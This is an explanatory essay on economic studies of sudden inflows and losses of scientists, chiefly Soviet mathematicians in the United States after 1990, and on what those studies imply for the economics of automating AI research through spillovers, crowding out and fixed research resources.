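# What Sudden Arrivals of Top Researchers Suggest About Automated AI Research

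## Sudden arrivals of researchers and the question about AI

Economists call a sudden, unplanned change in the number of researchers a supply shock. If thousands of capable researchers joined a scientific field within a few years, the people already working there (the incumbents) might produce more, because they could use the newcomers' ideas and methods. A gain that one researcher draws from another's ideas or presence is called a spillover. The incumbents might also produce less, because the newcomers would take posts, grants and journal pages that would otherwise have gone to them. A loss from competition for scarce resources is called crowding out. Some incumbents might move to other topics. Spillovers and crowding out can happen at once. The economists Borjas and Doran (2014) point out in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* that scientists who learn from one another also compete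 for jobs, journal space and readers' attention, so nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

The question now also concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, from proposing experiments to interpreting the results. Much of that work is laborious, such as adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests, comparing model outputs and finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. AI systems already do part of it. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research suggests that the top researchers behind the biggest advances may number only in the double digits. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies at once.

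Automating AI research would resemble a sudden wave of immigration more than the ordinary growth of a field. A field normally grows by training students, which takes years, so budgets and laboratories have time to grow too. Émigré scientists arrive already trained, and so would copies of an AI system. In both cases, the supply of research labour can rise much faster than the supply of everything else research needs.

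### The main episodes

Political events in the twentieth century produced the best-studied supply shocks in science. The earliest of these reduced the number of scientists arriving. The United States restricted immigration in 1921, and in 1924 Congress tightened the rules by capping each country's yearly arrivals at two percent of the people from that country in the 1890 census. Immigration from Italy fell by more than 90 percent, while immigration from Britain and Ireland fell by only 19 percent. The law exempted professors and students, but many still stayed away. In *Immigration and Innovation*, Moser, Parsa and San (2025) use the biographies of 82,094 American scientists to estimate that the country lost 1,164 scientists born in Eastern and Southern Europe, about 38 a year between 1925 and 1955.

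On April 7, 1933, Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. It applied the law to Austria after annexing the country in 1938. More than 1,000 academics lost their posts. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012) reports that mathematics lost 18.7 percent of its researchers, physics 15.0 percent and chemistry 14.1 percent. The dismissed physicists were cited far more than average, having received 64 percent of all citations to the physics papers that German and Austrian departments had published before 1933.

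Some of these people then moved elsewhere. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, followed all 535 professors and lecturers of chemistry at German and Austrian universities. They found 93 dismissals, or 17.4 percent, and 26 chemists who later worked in the United States. Their count is separate from Waldinger's and runs a year longer.

The Soviet case came six decades later. For most of the Soviet period, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with Western colleagues because the authorities opened letters and required special permission to publish abroad. These restrictions ended around 1990. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that 1,051 of 12,224 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians were already active. The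 newcomers increased the number of mathematicians in the country by just over one percent, but they had published far more than the average American mathematician and were concentrated in a few subjects. In the ten fields most typical of Soviet mathematics, they came to write about 12 percent of the papers published in the United States.

| Event | Field | Direction | What the economists measured |
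|---|---|---|---|
| US immigration quotas, 1921 and 1924 | Physical sciences | Fewer arrivals | Patents of scientists in the United States |
| Dismissals in Germany from 1933 and Austria from 1938 | Physics, chemistry, mathematics | Departure | Papers and citations of the departments and of colleagues who stayed |
| Émigré chemists in the United States, after 1933 | Chemistry | Arrival | US patents by American inventors |
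| Soviet mathematicians in the United States, after 1990 | Mathematics | Arrival | Papers and citations of American mathematicians |

The arrivals had different effects, and the difference needs explaining. Borjas and Doran found that the American mathematicians whose work was closest to the Soviet specialties published less after the Soviet mathematicians arrived, while Moser and colleagues found that American inventors patented more in the émigré chemists' fields.

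### How a natural experiment works

Simply comparing departments with and without eminent scientists would not show how much these scientists help their colleagues. A star may raise a department's output, but productive departments also attract stars, and, as Waldinger notes, good scientists bring in money for equipment. A star's colleagues would therefore look productive even if the star had taught them nothing. Studies of immigration have the same problem, because migrants tend to settle where jobs are already growing.

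Medical researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which patients receive a drug. Nobody can assign mathematicians to universities that way, but an outside event occasionally does something similar. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular account of that year's economics prize, gives the example of Fidel Castro's unexpected decision in April 1980 to let Cubans leave. Between May and September, 125,000 moved to the United States. Many settled in Miami, whose labour force grew by about seven percent. Because Castro's decision set the timing, rather than a boom in Florida, the economist David Card could compare changes in wages and employment in Miami with those in four other cities and attribute the difference to the arrivals.

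Surprise matters because people who see a shock coming adjust to it beforehand. Almost no one foresaw the Soviet collapse. As late as 1988, a Western economist who specialised in the Soviet Union wrote that its citizens enjoyed "massive economic security". So American mathematicians in the 1970s and 1980s did not pick their subjects with Soviet competitors or collaborators in mind.

The subjects each country was strong in depended a good deal on accident. Andrey Kolmogorov, who did important work on probability, founded a school in Moscow that attracted gifted students for decades, including Vladimir Arnold, who opened up a new branch of topology. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard did much the same for the topology of manifolds. As a result, the Soviet Union and the United States had very different strengths. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers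 on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Americans working on integral equations therefore stood to gain or lose much more from the newcomers than American statisticians did.

That contrast allows a comparison of more and less exposed researchers before and after the event, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose American inventors took out 100 patents a year in the émigrés' fields before 1933 and 150 afterwards, while in other fields the number rose from 80 to 110. The increase of 50 overstates the émigrés' effect, since patenting was growing elsewhere too. Subtracting the increase of 30 in the other fields leaves an effect of 20 patents a year.

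In practice exposure is a matter of degree, and Borjas and Doran needed a number for each mathematician. They measured overlap, meaning how closely a person's earlier topics matched those of the Soviets, in three ways. One of these, the index of similarity, compares the share of a mathematician's papers in each field *j*, written *a*ⱼ, with the share of all Soviet papers in that field, written *s*ⱼ:

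*D* = 1 − ½ Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ|

The index equals 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and 0 if they have no field in common. Among the ten Americans with the most publications, it ran from 0.07 for Bang-Yen Chen to 0.41 for Avner Friedman. Borjas and Doran then fitted an equation to each person's output in each year, which in simplified form reads:

output = person effect + year effect + experience + θ × (overlap, counted only from 1992 on)

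The person effect accounts for lasting differences between mathematicians, such as talent, and the year effect for whatever happened to all of them at once. θ is the extra change in output after 1992 for mathematicians whose topics matched those of the Soviets. A positive θ would mean that spillovers outweighed competition for these mathematicians, and a negative one the reverse.

The other studies apply the same logic to different units. Waldinger compares university departments, which the dismissals affected very unevenly. Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians, almost 10 percent of its chemists and none of its physicists. A companion article, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012), covers the individual scientists who stayed in Germany, over the period 1925 to 1938.

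For the chemists, Moser and colleagues compare 166 patent classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held US patents. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these, and the other 106 serve as the comparison group. Using only fields in which German-speaking chemists worked is sensible because they had dominated chemistry early in the century, and their fields might have grown in America even without refugees. The émigrés could still have moved into whatever looked promising once they reached the United States, so Moser and colleagues repeat the calculation with the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when exile could not yet have influenced their choice of topic.

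The fields in which Eastern and Southern Europeans were strong might have been declining even without the quotas. Canada did not impose such quotas, so Moser and colleagues argue that if the fields were declining for other reasons, Canadian patents in them should have declined too.

All of these comparisons depend on assumptions that no data can fully confirm. *ECON 730*, a university course on causal inference, lists two: the exposed and unexposed groups would have moved in parallel without the event, and nobody acted on it in advance. Economists can at least check whether the groups moved in parallel before the event. The method also finds only differences between groups, so it would miss an effect that reached everyone equally. Borjas and Doran partly address this problem for mathematics. Only 5 percent of the references in the ten most American fields were to work in Soviet-dominated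 ones, so few new ideas are likely to have reached the comparison group. Automated AI research would be much harder to study this way, because researchers can see it coming and it may reach every part of the field at about the same time, leaving no unexposed group.

### What papers, citations and patents measure

Papers are the easiest output to count, and mathematics has unusually good records because the American Mathematical Society gives every author a unique number, which distinguishes people with the same name. However, paper counts do not measure quality, and they vary widely. Among the American mathematicians in the Soviet study who published at all between 1978 and 2008, the most common total was one paper and the highest was 801, so a fairly small number of people can change the average substantially. Borjas and Doran also had to give each co-author full credit for a joint paper,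 because their data did not show who had written it with whom.

Citations come closer to measuring whether anyone used the work. They build up over years, which puts recent papers at a disadvantage, although comparing papers from the same year removes much of that problem. They also depend on clerical details such as the spelling of names. When Borjas and Doran matched the mathematical society's records to a commercial citation database, they could link 59 percent of the papers written at American addresses in the late 1980s but only 16 percent of those written at Soviet ones. For comparisons between countries, they mostly used the society's own, narrower citation counts. A fall in citations may mean that a researcher's work got worse, or that it was as good as before and readers had more to choose from.

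Patents record inventions that someone thought worth protecting, so they measure invention well in chemistry but poorly in physics. In late-twentieth-century surveys, only inventors in chemicals and pharmaceuticals rated patents as their most effective protection. Several émigré physicists worked on the Manhattan Project, where their work was often secret and rarely patented. Moser and colleagues therefore kept to chemistry, even though the most famous refugees were physicists. Linking patents to people also introduces errors. In the quota study, the crudest way of matching names produced false matches more than 80 percent of the time. Adding birth dates, full names and disciplines brought the rate below 5 percent in the physical sciences.

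It also matters whose output a study counts. Borjas and Doran concentrate on incumbents. The study of the chemists also counts inventors who first entered a field after the émigrés came, so it could show a field growing even if the incumbents' output did not. People who give up research drop out of the records. Some of the mathematicians who stopped publishing after 1992 may have gone into finance or management, as Borjas and Doran acknowledge in their later review, and the data don't show what they achieved there.

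## How added researchers change the output of those already there

Economists can put spillovers and crowding out into one formula and work out which is larger. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, adapt such a formula from theories of economic growth and apply it to mathematics:

*Y* = *A*^φ × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

Here *Y* is the amount of research produced, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of ideas they can draw on. *K* is the complementary inputs, or whatever researchers need besides their own labour. Borjas and Doran give faculty posts and computing resources as examples for mathematicians. The formula is a production function, the economists' term for a formula that relates inputs to output. Its form, in which powers of the inputs are multiplied together, is called Cobb-Douglas.

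The exponents are elasticities, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. If α is 0.4, 10 percent more posts and computers raise output by about 4 percent. φ measures the strength of spillovers. If φ is 0.2, a 10 percent larger stock of ideas raises output by about 2 percent, with the same people in the same posts.

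The exponents on *K* and *L* add up to one, so doubling both the posts and the mathematicians would double the output if the stock of ideas stayed the same. Ideas have a separate term because they are nonrivalrous, meaning that any number of mathematicians can use a theorem at once, whereas a professorship supports one person at a time. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) points out that this property sets ideas apart from nearly all other economic goods. If the stock of ideas doubles along with the posts and the mathematicians, output more than doubles.

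### With and without more posts

Suppose that the stock of ideas grows in proportion to the number of researchers, so that 10 percent more researchers means 10 percent more ideas. Dividing the production function by *L* gives the output per researcher:

*Y*/*L* = *A*^φ × (*K*/*L*)^α

A researcher's output thus depends on the ideas available and on the complementary inputs per researcher. New arrivals add ideas but, unless *K* grows too, leave each researcher with fewer of those inputs. Economists usually state the result for the marginal product, the extra output from one more researcher. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the marginal product is a fixed fraction of average output per researcher, so the two change by the same percentage.

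Let *m* be the proportional rise in the number of researchers and *k* the proportional rise in complementary inputs. For small changes the percentages simply add up:

change in an incumbent's marginal product = φ*m* − α(*m* − *k*)

If *K* stays fixed, *k* is zero and the change is (φ − α)*m*, so incumbents gain only if φ is larger than α. If *K* grows as fast as the number of researchers, the second term disappears and the change is φ*m*, so incumbents gain if there are any spillovers.

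Suppose ten mathematicians join 100 who each write one paper a year, with illustrative values of φ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. The additional ideas raise everyone's output by 2 percent, but sharing the same posts and computers among more people lowers it by 4 percent, so each incumbent loses 2 percent. The incumbents now write about 98 papers and the newcomers about 10, for a total of 108, up 8 percent. If posts and computers also increase by 10 percent, each incumbent gains 2 percent and the total rises by about 12 percent. Incumbents break even when *K* grows by 5 percent, half as fast as the workforce.

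Borjas and Doran call the case with fixed *K* the short run and the case with adjusted *K* the long run, but the time between them depends on who pays for the research. In the example, each post and computer yields 8 percent more research after the arrivals, because more people are available to make good use of it. That would lead a company to increase *K*. Universities may not, since legislatures and deans set their budgets on other grounds. Borjas and Doran describe the demand for academic research in American mathematics after 1992 as "completely inelastic", meaning that the number of research jobs hardly responded to the influx.

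The result also depends on how many new ideas the newcomers are assumed to bring. According to Borjas and Doran, the Soviet émigrés' earlier papers equalled 3.4 percent of American output, about three times what their numbers alone would suggest, so they may have brought more than their share of ideas. Ideas can also arrive without people. Once the Soviet restrictions ended, Americans could learn from mathematicians who stayed in Moscow and did not compete with them for American posts. In other cases, newcomers may bring few new ideas. If 10 percent more researchers brought only 3 percent more ideas, incumbents in the example would lose 3.4 percent with *K* fixed, instead of 2 percent.

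Past results can even make the next discovery harder, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Cunningham and colleagues' models of AI research allow past results to make discovery either easier or harder. The φ in the formula above is best read as the net effect of past results on new discoveries, which could be small or negative in a field that has used up its easier problems.

### Why the total almost always grows

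Newcomers can crowd out individual researchers even as the field's total output grows. With *K* fixed, the total output of incumbents and newcomers changes by (1 + φ − α)*m*. Since α is less than one, the total rises even without spillovers. In the example with φ = 0, each incumbent's output falls by 4 percent, but the ten newcomers add more than the incumbents lose, and the total rises by 6 percent.

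Total output would stay the same only if α − φ equaled one. Adding researchers would then have no effect, and only more complementary inputs could increase output. A fixed number of posts would impose this nearly absolute limit if nobody could do research without a post. Each newcomer who found a job would push someone else out of research, and total output would change only if the newcomer were better than the person who left.

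This is one way to interpret the Soviet case, in which Borjas and Doran found no clear growth in the total number of papers and pointed to the nearly constant number of research posts. But the influx was small for such a test. With φ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and *K* fixed, a 3.4 percent increase in effective labour would raise the total by only 2.7 percent. The actual total was 2.5 percent below one of Borjas and Doran's two estimates of what it would have been without the influx and 3.8 percent above the other. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The results fit a nearly absolute limit, but they don't exclude the modest growth that the ordinary formula predicts.

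The Cobb-Douglas form is a convenient assumption. In a footnote, Borjas and Doran quote Jones on its use for the production of ideas: "we have little reason to believe that it is correct". Its weak point is that it assumes additional researchers can always make up for missing posts or equipment, although less and less efficiently. This hardly matters for a 10 percent increase in researchers, but it matters a great deal for the increases that people expect from AI. With the same values as before, a thousandfold increase in researchers and no change in *K* would multiply total output by about 250 and reduce each researcher's output to a quarter of its previous level.

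Few people who run experiments would believe that the same laboratory could produce 250 times as much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies a more general production function to AI companies, with research compute as *K*. Cobb-Douglas is one special case of this function, which also allows labour to be a much poorer substitute for compute.

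### Differences between fields

So far every researcher has been interchangeable. The Soviet newcomers, however, were concentrated in certain fields, and an extra specialist in differential equations is not much use to a department that needs a statistician. Borjas and Doran therefore replace the simple headcount *L* with a combination of the fields. For two fields it is:

*L* = (*A*₁^θ × *L*₁^β + *A*₂^θ × *L*₂^β)^(1/β)

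*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the numbers of researchers in the two fields, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the ideas useful within each. The exponent θ measures the spillover within a field. For example, a new technique in geometric topology may help other topologists a lot without helping quantum theorists. The exponent β determines the elasticity of substitution between fields, σ = 1/(1 − β), which measures how easily work in one field can replace work in the other. If σ is very high, it matters little which field a new researcher joins, but if σ is low, one more researcher soon adds little to a field that grows faster than the rest.

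Suppose again that ideas grow in proportion to the number of researchers, this time within each field. If the number of researchers rises by *m*₁ in the first field and *m*₂ in the second, the marginal product of a researcher in the first field changes, relative to the second, by:

(θ − 1/σ)(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

The term 1/σ is the loss from competition within the crowded field. Here θ is the spillover alone, whereas the regression coefficient θ introduced earlier measures the net result after competition. Suppose the number of researchers rises by 12 percent in one field and 4 percent in the other, a gap of 8 percentage points, with θ = 0.1 and σ = 2. Since (0.1 − 0.5) × 8 = −3.2, researchers in the more exposed field lose 3.2 percent relative to the others. They would gain only if θ were above 0.5, or if the fields were much closer substitutes.

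*K* does not appear in this formula. New posts and computers raise output in both fields by the same proportion, so the gap between them remains even after *K* has fully adjusted. This conclusion assumes that *K* is a common pool. If universities created the new posts specifically in the crowded field, the gap could narrow. It would also narrow if some researchers left that field for the other, since *m*₁ − *m*₂ would shrink.

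In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran extend the same algebra to other groups, such as members of a department or people who write papers together, each with its own spillover and elasticity of substitution. A researcher whose co-author leaves loses a collaborator, but may mainly face less competition when a distant specialist on the same topic leaves. Economists who study different groups can therefore correctly find effects of opposite sign.

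### Why comparing fields cannot reveal the general spillover

The exponent φ is missing from the formula for the gap too. It measures the general spillover, which raises the productivity of every researcher in the science by the same proportion, so subtracting one field from another removes it. For a researcher in the first field, the full change with *K* fixed is:

(φ − α + 1/σ)*m* + (θ − 1/σ)*m*₁

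where *m* is now the growth of the combined labour of both fields. If *K* grows by *m* as well, the α drops out. In the example, with two fields of roughly equal weight, the number of researchers rises by about 8 percent on average. Combined labour rises by about 10 percent, because spillovers within each field make every researcher count for a little more. The results for two values of φ are:

| General spillover φ | Complementary inputs | More exposed field | Less exposed field | Difference |
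|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed | −3.8% | −0.6% | −3.2 points |
| 0 | Up 10% | +0.2% | +3.4% | −3.2 points |
| 0.2 | Fixed | −1.8% | +1.4% | −3.2 points |
| 0.2 | Up 10% | +2.2% | +5.4% | −3.2 points |

Researchers in both fields lose in the first row and gain in the last, but an economist who compared the two fields would find the same difference of 3.2 points in every case. More data would not distinguish the cases, because everyone in the natural experiment experiences the same total shock. Borjas and Doran acknowledge that this limitation applies to their own study of American mathematicians and to the other natural experiments with scientists that they discuss.

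This problem is common in economics, where it is called the missing intercept. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, give the example of an increase in US government spending that reaches Virginia more than Wisconsin. Comparing the two states shows how the extra local spending affects local output. But if the central bank responds by raising interest rates, output falls in both states, and the comparison cannot show that shared fall. Similarly, the year effect in Borjas and Doran's regression removes the general spillover along with the effects of recessions and changes in publishing habits.

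Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) gives the full effect on the exposed group as the measured gap plus the event's effect on the comparison group. In the last row of the table, that is −3.2 plus 5.4, or a gain of 2.2 percent. Estimating the effect on a whole science therefore requires separate evidence about the comparison group.

Borjas and Doran used American mathematicians' publications up to 1991 to predict how much these mathematicians would publish in later years. The quarter whose work overlapped least with Soviet mathematics was predicted to publish 901 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, but published 1,253, or 39 percent more. General spillover from the Soviet émigrés can hardly explain more than a small part of the excess, because they added only a few percent to American mathematics, and researchers in the least Soviet fields rarely cited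 Soviet-dominated ones. Something else probably raised publication in the 1990s, or the prediction was poor. Either problem could also distort the estimate for mathematics as a whole.

Borjas and Doran's longer-run calculation has a different problem. It counts any general spillover as something that would have happened anyway, because it removes the effect of overlap with Soviet topics but leaves the year effects in place.

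Comparing whole countries that received many émigrés with those that received almost none would show the effect of having more mathematicians and fewer free posts in a country. It would still miss most of the general spillover, because a theorem published in Boston is just as available in Tokyo.

Matthes and colleagues propose a statistical remedy that combines comparisons between regions with changes in the whole economy over time. It requires further assumptions, chiefly that a few common influences explain most of what the regions have in common, and it needs plenty of data. With yearly figures for American states, the method gave little information about the national effect of government spending, while quarterly figures for counties gave a much clearer answer about stock-market wealth. The history of science provides less data, because the Soviet collapse was a single event.

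## Soviet mathematicians and competition for a fixed number of posts

The Soviet collapse happened only once, but Borjas and Doran could trace its effects on individual American mathematicians up to 2008. They argue that those working closest to Soviet specialties did worse because they faced more competition for university posts and journal space. The evidence that these mathematicians did worse is fairly good, but it is much less clear how much they lost or whether American mathematics as a whole grew.

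### New ideas and new competitors

Soviet mathematics became isolated after 1936, when the authorities began a campaign against Nikolai Luzin, a mathematician at Moscow State University. They accused him, among other things, of saving his main results for foreign journals. Stalin spared Luzin's life, but Soviet mathematicians began to publish almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. Even after Victor Kac defected in 1977, he had to use Italian pseudonyms to publish his work with his adviser, who had stayed in the Soviet Union.

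American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but many American scientists did not read the translations. In 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and two translated journals had already reported it.

Isolation also helped produce the differences in specialty that Borjas and Doran's comparison relies on. In the late 1980s, almost 18 percent of Soviet papers were on partial and ordinary differential equations, compared with about 5 percent of American papers.

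When contact resumed around 1990, Americans gained new ideas immediately. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even Soviet papers from before 1990, which Americans could in principle have read earlier, received about 40 percent more American citations than expected from the earlier trend.

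Reshetikhin also took a job at Harvard, so he competed for posts as well as contributing ideas. The émigrés who settled in the United States were strong competitors. Between 1978 and 1991 they had published an average of 17.8 papers each, compared with 6.7 for American incumbents. From 1992 to 2008 they averaged 27.2, while the Americans averaged 6.8. However, the émigrés wrote less than 4 percent of the papers in the ten most American fields, compared with about 12 percent in the ten most Soviet ones.

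### Fewer papers and citations

Borjas and Doran measured each American's overlap with Soviet mathematics in two ways besides the index of similarity. The first is the ordinary correlation between the shares of a person's papers in each field and the shares of all Soviet papers. It equals 1 for a perfect match and is close to 0 for unrelated work. The second, the index of intensity, gives more weight to fields in which the Soviets wrote many papers:

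*I* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*S*ⱼ / max(*S*)

Here *a*ⱼ is again the share of the person's papers in field *j*, *S*ⱼ is the number of Soviet papers in that field, and max(*S*) is the number in the largest Soviet field. Someone who wrote only on partial differential equations, the largest field, would score 1.

θ is the change in yearly output after 1992 for a mathematician with full overlap compared with one with none. Its estimates are negative for all three indices. The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure each estimate's uncertainty. An estimate smaller in magnitude than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero.

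| Overlap index | Papers a year | Citations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.133 (0.036) | −19.6 (1.6) |
| Intensity | −0.047 (0.028) | −14.8 (1.3) |
| Similarity | −1.523 (0.113) | −69.2 (4.6) |

When overlap is measured by the correlation, going from no overlap to full overlap lowers a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year and lowers citations to each year's papers, counted through 2009, by about 20. The evidence is stronger for a fall in citations than for a fall in papers, because the index of intensity gives an estimate for papers that is not clearly different from zero.

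The losses also lasted. For 2000 to 2008, the correlation implies a loss of 0.12 papers and 25 citations a year. Borjas and Doran had expected universities to move resources into the affected fields eventually, but they found little sign of this. They also point out that academics who stop publishing for a few years rarely start again.

Average yearly output changed at about the time the Soviet mathematicians arrived. Before 1990, the quarter of mathematicians with the most overlap were publishing slightly more each year, while the quarter with the least were publishing slightly less. After 1990, the output of the quarter with the most overlap fell steeply. The earlier difference in trends would have made a loss in that group look smaller.

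### How large the loss was

Borjas and Doran say that the influx reduced the average American's productivity "by around a third". They multiply 0.13 papers a year by 17 years, which gives 2.2 papers, and compare this with the average of 6.8 papers per American. But the calculation assumes that the average American went from no overlap to full overlap, and hardly anyone was close to full overlap. Among the ten most prolific Americans, Avner Friedman had the highest correlation, at 0.63. The average among American advisers of doctoral students was 0.09. A mathematician with that much overlap would lose about 0.2 papers over 17 years, or 3 percent.

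The other indices give estimates of very different sizes. For example, Friedman and Bang-Yen Chen were far apart on every index. Friedman's predicted loss is larger than Chen's by about 0.08 papers a year using the correlation, 0.02 using the index of intensity, and 0.52 using the index of similarity. All three estimates have the same sign, but the largest is more than 20 times the smallest.

Comparing groups avoids extrapolating to full overlap. The quarter of American mathematicians with the highest similarity index published 4,015 papers a year from 1992 to 1999, 21 percent fewer than their earlier careers predicted. A second calculation, covering the years up to 2008, gives a loss of 14 percent. In their later review, Borjas and Doran give a figure of about 25 percent for exposed mathematicians and no longer mention the figure of one third.

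These group figures have their own weakness: they depend on the index of similarity, which partly measures how many fields a person works in. A mathematician who has published in only one field cannot score higher than that field's share of Soviet papers, which was at most about 0.10, so higher scores require work in several fields. Americans with papers in ten or more fields averaged 92 papers between 1978 and 2008, compared with 6 for those with papers in one or two. The most exposed quarter were expected to write more than half of all American papers.

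The comparison is therefore partly between very productive mathematicians and less productive ones. If everyone's output had fallen by 10 percent for some unrelated reason, the productive group would have lost more papers per person, and the regression would have counted the difference as an effect of overlap. People selected for an unusually productive period also tend to fall back towards the average afterwards. The regression's person effects do not solve either problem, because they remove only differences that stay constant over time.

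Working in many fields may also have mattered in itself. In *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2017) also use the Soviet collapse to compare specialist and generalist theoretical mathematicians. They argue that the relative advantage of each group depends on how fast their field is changing. If so, some of the difference that Borjas and Doran attribute to Soviet competition may instead come from the difference between generalists and specialists.

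### Highly cited papers and co-authors

A fall in the average need not harm a science much if its best researchers do better. Borjas and Doran therefore counted papers that ranked near the top worldwide in citations among those published in the same year. After 1992, the quarter of Americans with the highest correlation wrote about 18 percent fewer papers in the top tenth and about 15 percent fewer in the top twentieth. (The article's text gives the larger decline, a coefficient of −0.204, for the top twentieth. Its table assigns that coefficient to the top tenth and gives −0.160 for the top twentieth.)

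For the top one percent of papers, the estimated declines based on the correlation and the index of intensity are not distinguishable from zero, and the index of similarity shows no decline. The later review describes a dramatic decline for papers at the 95th or 99th percentile, but the estimates support this only for the 95th.

At least 666 American mathematicians, or 2.8 percent, wrote a paper with an émigré after 1992. The share was 5.7 percent among the most exposed quarter, and 8 percent among those in that quarter at the 25 leading institutions. Exposed mathematicians who wrote with an émigré produced as many highly cited papers as before, while exposed mathematicians who did not produced about 19 percent fewer.

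Collaboration may have offset the competition, since a co-author gains directly from what an émigré knows. But émigrés probably preferred to work with strong mathematicians, who might have done well anyway. Anyone who stopped publishing in 1992 also could not become a co-author later, so the co-authors are all people who kept publishing. Borjas and Doran acknowledge that the comparison does not prove that collaboration caused the difference. Even the co-authors did not write more highly cited papers than before.

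### The young bore most of the loss

Tenured professors keep their posts when a strong competitor arrives, so new arrivals compete mainly for vacancies. An influx that is small compared with the whole profession can therefore make up a large share of one year's hiring. The émigrés added only about one percent to the number of American mathematicians, but in the American Mathematical Society's hiring survey for 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 percent of newly hired faculty and 15 percent of those hired into tenured or tenure-track posts.

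The survey also found that 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991, an unprecedented rate. It named the growing number of highly qualified recent immigrants as a leading cause.

Among incumbents, too, the losses fell mostly on those early in their careers. Borjas and Doran estimated the chance that a mathematician still active in a given year would publish nothing afterwards. Full overlap, as measured by the correlation, raised this chance by about 50 percent after 1992. It tripled the chance for mathematicians with less than ten years' experience, while the estimates for more experienced mathematicians were small and not distinguishable from zero. The data do not show whether those who stopped publishing had given up research or could no longer get their papers accepted.

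Many who continued to publish changed institutions. Full overlap raised the probability of moving by 22 percentage points for mathematicians who first published after 1980, and by 10 points for older ones. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 points more likely to move if their institution hired an émigré, but older colleagues were not. Even among colleagues at the same institution, those with the most overlap were the most likely to leave.

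Borjas and Doran also report that people who left an institution that hired émigrés went to much weaker ones, which had published 91 percent fewer papers. This number is hard to interpret because elite institutions hired many of the émigrés, and almost anyone who leaves a place like Berkeley or MIT moves to an institution that publishes less. The calculation does not adjust for the size of the institution that people left. When Borjas and Doran looked at overlap, they found no clear link between a mover's overlap and the quality of the new institution. The evidence that exposed young mathematicians moved more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that Soviet competition pushed them to much weaker institutions.

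The émigrés also trained students, whose later work Borjas and Doran tracked using a database of doctoral advisers. These students published between 0.2 and 0.3 more papers a year than students of American advisers. For students who graduated after 1992, having an American adviser with full overlap, again measured by the correlation, reduced output by about 0.4 papers a year.

Only about 3 percent of students had a Soviet adviser, so their gain adds 0.007 papers a year to the average for all students. The other 97 percent had advisers whose average correlation was 0.09, which gives an average loss of 0.038 papers a year. The net effect is a loss of about 0.03 papers per student each year. But this estimate comes from comparing students of different advisers, and good students may have chosen advisers whose subjects were doing well. Comparing earlier and later students of the same adviser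 reduces the effect of full overlap from 0.4 papers to 0.18, with a standard error of 0.11. The average loss then falls to less than 0.01 papers a year and could easily be zero.

### Posts and journal space

The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only 2.3 percent between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, from 6,008 to 6,147. In the 82 leading departments, it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Not all of the 336 émigrés took posts in PhD-granting departments, but if they had, the 139 additional posts would have covered fewer than half of them.

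Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and Derek Bok, the university's president, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, but all of them refused. Inflation-adjusted federal funding for university research in mathematics also fell slightly during the 1990s.

A mathematician who loses a research post can still prove theorems, but usually has less time for it. Borjas and Doran mention heavier teaching loads, fewer contacts and jobs on Wall Street. They also think attention was scarce. The leading people in a field can read only so much, so when many good papers arrive at once, some that would otherwise have been read and cited are not. Adding research posts would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

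Mathematicians compete for posts mostly within their own country, but for journal space with authors everywhere. A mathematician in Tokyo could lose journal space to Soviet authors even if none moved to Japan. To separate the two kinds of competition, Borjas and Doran repeated their regression for 26 countries. They compared the results with the number of émigrés each country received, adjusted for quality, and with an index of how much its mathematicians shared journals with the rest of the world. The table shows some of the results for the index of similarity.

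| Country | Émigrés | Émigrés as a share of incumbents | θ, papers a year | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 336 | 1.5% | −1.45 | Yes |
| Israel | 122 | 12.0% | −0.80 | No |
| France | 72 | 1.8% | −0.92 | Yes |
| India | 8 | 0.3% | −1.30 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 7 | 0.5% | −1.75 | Yes |
| Spain | 7 | 0.4% | +1.90 | Yes |
| Japan | 7 | 0.1% | +0.19 | No |
| China | 0 | 0.0% | +0.85 | No |

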